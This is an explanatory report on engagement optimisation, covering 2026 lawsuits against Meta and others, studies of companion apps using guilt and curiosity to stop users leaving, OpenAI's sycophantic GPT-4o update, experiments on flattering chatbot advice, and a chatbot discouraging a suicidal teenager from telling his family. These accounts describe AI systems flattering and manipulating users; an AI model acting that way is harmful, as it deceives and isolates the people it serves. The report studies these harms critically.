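Meta's researchers came closest to describing that possibility in a 2020 diagram by an Instagram researcher and his colleagues. It showed problematic use leading to poor sleep, low self-esteem and mental health problems, which in turn led to more problematic use. Critics fear this vicious circle, and the researcher confirmed in sworn testimony that the diagram contained a feedback loop. The diagram shows that Meta's own staff took the idea seriously, but as a conceptual model it does not show how strong the loop was or whether any ranking system had learned to exploit it.

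### The cases of 2026

Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old Californian, brought the first case to reach a jury that accused social media companies of harming children. She said she had become hooked on YouTube and Instagram in primary school. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, a Los Angeles jury found by ten votes to two that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their products and had failed to warn users of the dangers. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

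Jurors also found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud", which California law requires for punitive damages. The law's definition of malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that jurors thought the companies wanted to hurt her. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Both companies had said they would appeal.

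On 24 March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for breaking state laws on child exploitation. Investigators created a profile of a fictional 13-year-old girl, and child abusers inundated it with images and solicitations, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026). The verdict concerned predators and Meta misleading users about safety, so it has little bearing on whether ranking lowers mood or encourages compulsive use.

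A larger case went to trial in federal court in Oakland in August. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing addictive features and hiding their dangers. On 26 August, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, Meta settled with 47 states. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). The payments run over ten years, with at least $12.1 billion guaranteed and the rest dependent on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and making their own payments, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026).

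Together with NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), News Anyway lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and a block between midnight and 6am, both of which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours, except for direct messages and security alerts
- a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use
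- hidden like counts and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the options of turning off autoplay and using a feed that isn't personalised.

An independent auditor will check whether Meta has made the changes and whether they work. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, the daily limit will fall to one hour. Most of the terms restrict how long teenagers use the apps or remove things that draw them back. The terms don't require Meta to change what its ranking system maximises for teenagers who stay with the personalised feed.

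A second Los Angeles trial was due to follow, brought by K.D.B., an 18-year-old woman from Mississippi, and S.J., a 16-year-old girl. Meta settled with K.D.B. during jury selection, which left Snap as the only defendant, according to MyNewsLA.com's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that on 2 November Snap announced settlements with both plaintiffs, so the jury never heard the case. Families have also sued chatbot companies.

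### The companies' defence

Teenagers become depressed for many reasons, most of which existed before Instagram. Lawyers for Meta and Google argued that Kaley's problems came from a troubled home and the pandemic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Instagram, YouTube found liable in lawsuit* (2026). This kind of argument is hard to answer in an individual case. A girl whose parents fight may be depressed because of the fighting and spend more time on her phone to escape it. Her heavy use would then be a sign of the problem, and taking away the phone might remove something that helped her.

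The school districts respond with Meta's 2023 study of teenagers, which found no association between parental supervision and teenagers' control over their use. They overstate the study when they say it shows that parents and family circumstances aren't to blame. The study also checked family income and parents' marital status, but a family with married, well-off parents can still be unhappy. Control over use is also a different outcome from depression.

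FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the companies' lawyers also question whether "social media addiction" is a valid scientific idea. The main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses doesn't list it. Calling ordinary enthusiasm an addiction could lead people to treat a pastime as an illness, and could make users feel less able to change their habits than they are. Erwin Chemerinsky, the dean of Berkeley's law school, told the Los Angeles Times that all media try to keep people coming back. On that view, a court that penalises a company for a gripping feed might have trouble explaining how the feed differs from a gripping novel.

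Critics reply that Meta chose its vocabulary to suit itself. When one researcher asked whether to call the problem addiction, the reply in the document was "we would never want to say that!" The Tech Oversight Project's *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026), a press release from an advocacy group, calls "problematic use" the company's codeword for addiction. In 2022, Meta surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and 85% of those in the United States said social media can be addictive. But clinicians mostly see people who are already unwell, and their agreement that social media can be addictive doesn't show how often it is.

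What the condition is called matters more in court than it does for wellbeing. Meta asked people in surveys whether they had lost control of their use and whether it was damaging their lives, and the answers don't depend on the name. The same questions can also distinguish a feed from a novel. Most people who stay up late reading a novel are glad they did, whereas many people Meta surveyed wanted to use its products less and struggled to.

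### What trials can establish

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether it was more likely than not that two companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one woman. Researchers ask about general causation, which is whether a product causes a kind of harm across a population, and how often. The two questions can have different answers. Suppose 1,000 teenagers in a city are depressed, and 100 of them wouldn't be if social media didn't exist. Social media would then be an important cause of depression there, but the chance that it caused the depression of a plaintiff picked at random from the 1,000 would be only 10%, and a jury could rightly reject her claim. A jury could also be right that an app harmed one girl even if the app helped as many people as it hurt.

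Test cases are also not a random sample of users. Kaley's lawyers needed to persuade only nine of the twelve jurors, who had to choose between experts paid by each side. The same argument about evidence continued in May, when a judge heard a further phase of the New Mexico case. Meta's expert, Justin McCrary of Columbia Law School, said that the state's findings on teenagers' mental health were correlational (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026, *Meta expert disputes New Mexico testimony on social media mental health causation*).

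Settlements are weaker evidence still, because no jury weighs the facts. Meta denied the states' allegations. *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $201 billion. If Meta pays the full $17.1 billion over ten years, the average annual cost will be less than 1% of that revenue. A company might accept that cost to avoid the risk of a larger penalty or embarrassing testimony from its chief executive, even if it expected to win.

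Sworn testimony and internal documents are much better evidence about what a company knew. Employees wrote most of the documents before they had any reason to write with a jury in mind, and witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution. Cross-examination can also supply missing context, as Jimenez's testimony about sarcasm did. During a trial in Tennessee in August 2026, jurors saw a chat in which a Meta researcher named Wynter wrote that the claims in the states' lawsuits were "somewhat hard to refute". After Meta objected, the judge told the jurors that Wynter wasn't a lawyer and that they shouldn't treat the remark as a legal judgement, MLex (2026) reported. The message is evidence that someone inside the company found the accusations plausible, but not that he was right about the effects on users.

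The states' settlement could eventually produce better evidence on that point than a verdict would have. If Meta introduced the new limits in some states a few months before others, the auditor could compare teenagers' mood, sleep and use between the two groups of states. The comparison would also capture social effects that experiments on individuals miss, because whole groups of friends would face the same limits at once.

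## Chatbots and companion apps in use

Meta's internal research became public only through lawsuits and leaks, but anyone can test how a chatbot behaves by talking to it. For example, researchers have said goodbye to chatbots and recorded whether the replies discouraged them from leaving. It is harder to find out how months of chatbot conversations affect a lonely person, and there is less evidence.

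### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps let people talk to a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Many of these apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they benefit from longer conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps reply when a user tries to leave.

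The paper's summary refers to "real farewells", but the users were simulated. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played a user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot. The researchers then sent a goodbye, such as a message about logging off, and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them marked the ones they considered emotionally manipulative:

| App | Manipulative replies |
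|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Flourish, a wellbeing app included as a contrast, brings the average for all six down to 31%.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in an experiment. They had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of the five tactics, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

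| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
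| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell. In the most effective one, the chatbot said it had one more thing to say before the user left. The reported increase in engagement of up to 14 times refers to the number of messages sent, and the baseline was low because most people who got the neutral farewell sent none. The largest increase in time spent was 82 seconds.

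Such replies also reach only people who say goodbye. In three other sets of chatbot conversations, 12% to 23% contained a farewell, although the share was over half among the longest ones. If the five apps' users behave similarly, a manipulative reply would appear in about 4% to 9% of their conversations. If each reply added about 40 seconds, the tactics would lengthen a typical 15-minute conversation by 0.2% to 0.4% on average. Users might never notice this, but companies choose between product versions based on differences of this size.

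### Curiosity, anger and politeness

To find out why people stayed, De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how curious, guilty, angry or entertained they had felt after Jessie's reply. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of a tactic's effect was due to each feeling, testing whether the tactic increased the feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly stayed longer.

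Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra engagement. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words for every tactic but none of the extra time, as we would expect if people typed a quick retort and left. Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked. The analysis suggested the opposite when the chatbot claimed to need the user, perhaps because people found the neediness off-putting.

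A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the hint. The hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. It worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so people didn't need time to grow attached to the chatbot.

Curiosity seems to explain only a small part of the extra time, however. The hint added 82 seconds in the first experiment, but the analysis of the second attributed six or seven seconds to curiosity. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied after a manipulative message. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

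The questionnaire had no questions about politeness, so the mediation analysis couldn't detect its influence. Many people may have felt it was rude to leave while the chatbot was still talking, even though they knew it was software.

The experiments show that a chatbot can keep people talking after they have said they want to leave, without making the conversation more enjoyable for them. This is a small but clear case of engagement rising against users' wishes. Staying another minute out of politeness isn't compulsive use, though, and the experiments didn't measure loneliness.

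A company would lose from these tactics if they later drove people away. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 for a neutral reply, 74 when the chatbot described holding the user back and 70 when it claimed to need them. The hint, which had held people longest, averaged 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply, although people rated it as more manipulative. But these ratings were intentions about a fictional app, and people who saw the same hint every night might tire of it.

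### Where the tactics come from

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics came from optimisation, from developers' instructions or from some other effect of training. Companies have published little about how they build these chatbots, so the evidence is indirect.

In its simplest version, Chai's published training method rewarded replies that users answered, so it would have favoured replies that kept users talking after they said goodbye. Yet of the five apps that used the tactics, Chai used them least often. The researchers accessed Chai's chatbots through a programming interface, which may not select replies in the same way as the app, and the company may have changed its method since 2023.

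The mix of tactics also doesn't look efficiently optimised. The apps' most common tactic was a message that the user was leaving too soon, which was one of the two least effective tactics in the experiment. The hint, the most effective tactic, appeared less than half as often.

Much of this could be imitation, since language models learn from human writing. A friendly host might also say "Already?" to a guest who got up to leave after four exchanges, but the researchers didn't test how people reply in the same situation. The replies in which the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm resemble role-play fiction, where writers often describe physical actions.

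Users' choices may add to the effect. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked at random from popular characters. If people enjoy dramatic characters, an app that displays the most popular ones will select for possessive characters and show them to new users, even if nobody trained the model to be possessive.

Companies may also write emotional appeals deliberately. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a message that Character.AI displayed to people deleting their accounts, which warned that they would lose "the love that we shared". The message was part of the app's interface, not a chatbot's reply, so someone at the company presumably wrote or approved it. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can avoid the tactics, but it doesn't show how the other apps came to use them.

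A company could find out whether engagement training caused the manipulation by giving the same model the same instructions before and after that training, then comparing its replies when users say goodbye. Without that comparison, these apps are evidence of manipulation that raises engagement, but not yet evidence that it emerged without anyone intending it.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

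More is known about how one version of ChatGPT came to flatter its users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

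An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a user plans to quit her job tomorrow to sell candles. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9:

| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

At the lower weight, training favours candour. At the higher one it favours flattery, although the main signal still rates the candid answer higher.

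According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company had tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT on some of its users, and one called HH did best. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure at the company.

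OpenAI's experts also try out each new model by hand, and some of them thought this one seemed wrong. OpenAI wrote that the testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI released the model after its staff had already identified the problem. Either way, none of the tests a model had to pass before release checked for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users than to the testers' doubts.

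Users began complaining about the GPT-4o update almost at once. When a user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April 2025 and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use changes over time.

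This is the clearest public case in which users' approval of a deployed chatbot favoured behaviour that its developer later judged harmful. Nobody had asked for a model that encouraged impulsive decisions, but users' ratings shaped the model during training, and their approval in A/B tests helped HH beat other versions.

But OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The new training signal rewarded approval, not time spent or return visits. The employees said that people came back more often, but no published figure supports this. OpenAI also didn't report measuring users' mood, loneliness or control over their use, so we don't know whether the update made anyone worse off in these ways, or whether feeling worse brought people back.

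The quick reversal suggests that users' complaints can stop a harmful change, though in this case only partly. The version OpenAI restored, from March, was among the recent updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. The company made it the default again because it didn't want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August with GPT-5, which flattered users less, and some of them complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% rise in daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

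OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o in February. It said 0.1% of users still chose the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some protested that its successor didn't understand them as well. Their loyalty could reflect dependence on flattery or a reasonable liking for a warmer style, and the number of daily users doesn't show which.

### What flattering advice does to people

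Experiments have tested more directly how sycophancy affects people. The best known is by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the preprint of a study published in *Science* in 2026. They first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 models, partly by using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong, but on average the models told them they weren't at fault in 51% of cases.

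Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their own lives and discuss it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Half the experiment's conditions used a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other half used one that the researchers had made less agreeable. In a separate experiment, 804 people read about an invented dispute and a single reply from a chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic groups scored, on scales from 1 to 7:

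| Outcome | Own conflict, live chat | Invented dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 1.04 higher | 2.04 higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 0.49 lower | 1.45 lower |

Repairing the relationship meant, for example, apologising or changing one's own behaviour. One possible reason for the effect is that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The effects remained after the researchers controlled for personality and attitudes to AI, so they weren't limited to a few unusually gullible people.

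In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that chose between the two chatbots by ratings or return visits would probably keep the sycophantic one, even though it made people less willing to apologise.

The live experiment compared the two chatbots only with each other, so some of the difference may have come from the less agreeable one persuading people that they had behaved badly, and not from the sycophantic one making them more stubborn. The experiment also recorded whether participants intended to apologise or return to the chatbot, but not whether they later did.

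Even if people did return, it may be because they like being told they are right. A company would gain from the damage to their relationships only if that damage made them lonelier and the loneliness brought them back.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ibrahim and others that links prolonged exposure to sycophantic chatbots with falling satisfaction in human company. The research also found that chatbots partly displaced friends and family as people's preferred source of advice. These findings suggest a change in users' social lives, but they do not show whether people who become more isolated then use the chatbot more.

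### Relief from loneliness

A chatbot may also help. It costs little, is available at any hour, and lets people talk about the same problem as often as they want. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research by De Freitas and others, which found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. That research included a study in which 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes every day for a week.

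This finding is compatible with the manipulative goodbyes. A conversation can make someone feel less lonely and still last longer than they wanted.

Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks such as drafting emails and gradually began discussing personal matters. Loneliness was a common motive. One remote worker with few outside contacts described using the chatbot Claude as a "pseudo friend".

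Most participants said the chatbot filled gaps other people had left, such as the hours when a therapist wasn't available. Some couldn't afford therapy, and others didn't want to burden their friends. This fits the compensation account. However, the researchers recruited only people who used chatbots in this way at least once a week, so they wouldn't have met anyone who tried a chatbot when lonely and gave up.

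### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

Relief after a week might fade, or the chatbot might replace time with other people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer study, in which researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

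On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time socialising. We can't attribute either change to ChatGPT, because every group used it. Holidays or the time of year could have had the same effects.

The most widely reported result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the trial lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, with more signs of problematic use. The analysis accounted for people's earlier scores. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use beyond the daily minimum, so this result is no better evidence of cause than a survey finding.

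The randomised comparisons are stronger evidence about the chatbot's design. The engaging voice increased use to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. If more engaging designs were generally worse for people, the engaging voice should have produced the worst results.

When Fang and colleagues compared people with the same daily chatbot use, participants in both voice groups were slightly less lonely than those who used text and less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavier users, these advantages shrank or disappeared, and the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use.

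Comparing people with the same daily use may make the voices look better than they are, because it leaves out any harm the engaging voice does by making people talk for longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries summarise the trial as finding that the voice made no difference.

People assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but less dependent on the chatbot. The differences in loneliness in these comparisons were tiny, with coefficients of 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

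The trial also provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion app. The average participant used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. More than 70% of participants had never used a companion app. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any that developed in the first few days. Four members of the team worked for OpenAI, which had an interest in the outcome, though the company let them publish the unflattering result about heavy users.

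A better test would recruit lonely people, give some no chatbot and randomly vary how much the others could use one. It would also need to run long enough to show whether friendships faded.

### How many people become attached

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI examined a sample of ChatGPT conversations in 2025, after GPT-5's release, and found that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

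The figure is an estimate of signs that appeared in people's messages, based on OpenAI's own definition. It would miss someone who has stopped seeing friends in favour of ChatGPT but never mentions it. It could also wrongly include someone who writes "I'd be lost without you" as a joke after getting help with a spreadsheet.

False alarms matter a great deal when the condition is rare. Suppose OpenAI checked a million users and flagged 1,500 as attached. If it wrongly flagged one in every thousand people who weren't attached, about 1,000 of the 1,500 would be mistakes. If it also missed half of the people who were attached, their true number would be about 1,000, fewer than the 1,500 reported. With the same rate of misses but no false alarms, the true number would be 3,000.

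Attachment isn't necessarily harmful, and the estimate can't show whether ChatGPT caused it. The estimate covers a period after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, so the share may have been higher before. A weekly figure would also understate how many people were affected over a year if different people showed signs in different weeks.

Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use, looking for people who thought they had a problem. They identified three patterns: escaping into role play, relying on a chatbot for companionship, and asking question after question to learn things. Some people described neglecting other parts of their lives or relapsing after they tried to stop. These experiences match the usual meaning of compulsive use better than OpenAI's measure does.

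The researchers searched for words such as "addiction", so their sample can't show how common the problem is. Critics they cite doubt that chatbot addiction is a valid idea, because there is too little evidence that it impairs people's lives. The three patterns still suggest that loneliness is only one reason for heavy use. Shen and colleagues say chatbots are attractive because they give people exactly what they want with very little effort, which could appeal to someone with plenty of friends.

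### Case reports and lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. In March 2025, he began talking to it about suicide. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. He took his own life in April, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. By late November, the company faced five lawsuits over deaths.

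A case like this can show what a chatbot wrote, because the conversation is on record. A reply that steers someone away from his family is a direct example of the isolating behaviour that critics fear, and one example is enough to show, without a survey, that it can happen. It also suggests what researchers should look for in other conversations.

The record can't show why the model produced the reply. These conversations began in March, so the April update couldn't have started them, but earlier versions may also have learned from users' approval. OpenAI has said that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, an explanation unrelated to engagement. If that is right, a chatbot trained without regard to whether users return could have failed in the same way.

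Individual cases also cannot show how often chatbots cause such crises. ChatGPT has so many users that some will be in crisis for other reasons. If one in 100,000 of its 800 million weekly users had a breakdown unrelated to the chatbot in a given year, that would be 8,000 people, many of whom might have discussed it with ChatGPT. But reporters hear only about cases that someone recognises and is willing to talk about, so the true number could be far higher than 50.

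As evidence, lawsuits over chatbots have the same strengths and weaknesses as those against Meta. If a family alleges that a chatbot isolated a teenager, a court would need to know how much contact he had with other people before and after he began confiding in it. Even if that contact clearly declined, something other than the chatbot might have caused it.

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, found that an earlier model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance when she tested it with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The cases may reveal more about what OpenAI knew. Courts could order the company to hand over its A/B tests, which might show whether the versions of ChatGPT that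 brought people back most often also discouraged more of them from seeking help elsewhere.

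## Attempts to change what is optimised

Platforms have tried optimising for several targets other than engagement. The results partly test whether engagement was the problem, because if it was, changing the target should help users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) presents many of these results, collected at a one-day workshop with staff from seven platforms and outside researchers. Some of its evidence comes from published studies and leaked documents, and some from company experiments that outsiders can't check.

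Cunningham and colleagues point out that "the platform maximises X" can mean four things. X may be a term in the ranking formula, the result of the one- or two-week test that decides whether a change launches, a team's goal over six to twelve months, or a goal for the whole company. Changing one of these may achieve little if the others stay the same. For example, engineers might add a term for how worthwhile people find a post while the launch test still measures time spent. A version that makes the feed more worthwhile but slightly less time-consuming would then fail the test.

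### Chronological feeds

The simplest alternative is to show the newest posts first. Facebook and Instagram tried a version of this on some users in 2020. Over three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

The content people saw also got worse in some respects. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the normal ranking includes terms that push such sources down. Moehring and colleagues add that a chronological feed encourages spam, since an account that posts constantly is always near the top. These experiments therefore removed the engagement predictions and some of the quality controls together, so they can't show the effect of removing either alone.

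### Ranking by survey answers

A platform can instead rank posts partly by predicting how users would answer a survey question about them. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

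Survey answers are scarce, so the predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both are normally distributed, a model with that correlation would pick the better of two posts about 56% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model is more useful to a platform with thousands of posts to choose from, because showing only the 1% with the highest predictions would raise the average answer by about half a standard deviation.

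But the posts that the model scores highest will include many that it overrates. For example, if it has learned that people value appeals for sick children, it will also score fake appeals highly, which will give creators a reason to write them.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that people respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and that on five-point scales they rarely choose anything below four. YouTube tried to spread the answers out by offering options up to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That purpose was benign, but a company could also test different wordings until it found one that made its most engaging posts look good.

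Even an honest answer to a well-worded survey question may not reflect wellbeing, since a lonely person can be satisfied with an app that fills their evenings. A thumbs-up rating for a chatbot has the same limitation. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to get high ratings by encouraging gamblers.

### Results that reverse over time

Instead of asking people what they value, a platform can look for changes that keep them coming back for months or years. To do this, it keeps a holdout group, a random set of users who don't get a change that everyone else gets, and compares the two groups long after a normal test would have ended. Cunningham and colleagues describe three changes whose early results were misleading:

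| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms, such as those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout group after three months |
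| YouTube began ranking by watch time as well as clicks in 2012 | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |

Facebook has reported a similar reversal with notifications. When it sent people fewer, they used the app less at first, but their use rose over about a year.

A system that sends whatever notifications people are likely to click will send many to people who would have opened the app anyway. In a post on its engineering blog, Meta (2022) describes an Instagram model that estimates how much difference each notification makes and sends those that make the most. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications, and engagement didn't fall. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) reports a live test of reinforcement learning that took account of how each notification affects a user's later behaviour. The best version sent fewer notifications, people opened a larger share of them, and the number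 of daily users rose.

These results support the optimists' claim that platforms need satisfied users, and confirm that a short test can favour a change that reduces use in the long run. But they all measure use rather than wellbeing. Almost everyone who clicks on clickbait is disappointed by it, so it is the kind of content most likely to drive people away. A feed that made some people lonelier without annoying them might not reduce use in the long run.

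A system that estimates the effect of each notification could also make matters worse for some people. For example, a woman might open Instagram every morning with or without a notification, but open it at 11pm only if her phone buzzes. The system would drop the morning notification and keep the one that delays her sleep.

Cunningham and colleagues explain that it is difficult to choose the ranking weights that maximise long-term use, because each set of weights would need a large, long experiment and a company can test only a few. Past data cover many more combinations, but users and visits differ in ways the data don't record. Platforms therefore look for short-term signals that predict retention. Workshop participants generally found that signals requiring effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, were more valuable than quick reactions. YouTube adopted watch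 time as an improved short-term signal, and in 2026 the European Commission objected to TikTok's reliance on it.

Moehring and colleagues want the law to require platforms to run their 12-month comparisons, with a new holdout group every year. Each platform would freeze the product for that group, except for changes that prevent immediate harm without raising engagement or revenue. It would then publish the combined results, and an independent auditor would check them. Moehring and colleagues expect this to discourage changes that bring quick gains but leave people dissatisfied. However, they would let each platform decide how to measure long-term value to users, and one measure they mention is daily use, by which a user who kept trying and failing to quit would count as a success.

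### Small effects on wellbeing

The few experiments that measured wellbeing are less encouraging. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly conversations with friends and family. It then surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general wellbeing between users who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. If the groups were equal in size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. The change did lead 0.5% more people to give the product the highest satisfaction rating.

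Facebook's new target also caused problems with some topics. In 2021, the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to decide which political posts to promote.

An Instagram experiment that hid like counts had a similar result. The number of people who reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2%, but general wellbeing didn't change. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A participant from one platform said that "a narrow scope works", and that it is easier to protect teenagers from unwanted messages than to make them happier.

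Perhaps ranking has little effect on most people's wellbeing, in which case critics have overestimated the harm from optimising engagement. But most of the alternatives still had engagement as their main target, so they may have been too similar to the original to make much difference. Facebook's 2018 survey would probably also have missed a benefit limited to a few people, because an improvement of half a standard deviation for 2% of users would have raised the average by only 0.01 standard deviations.

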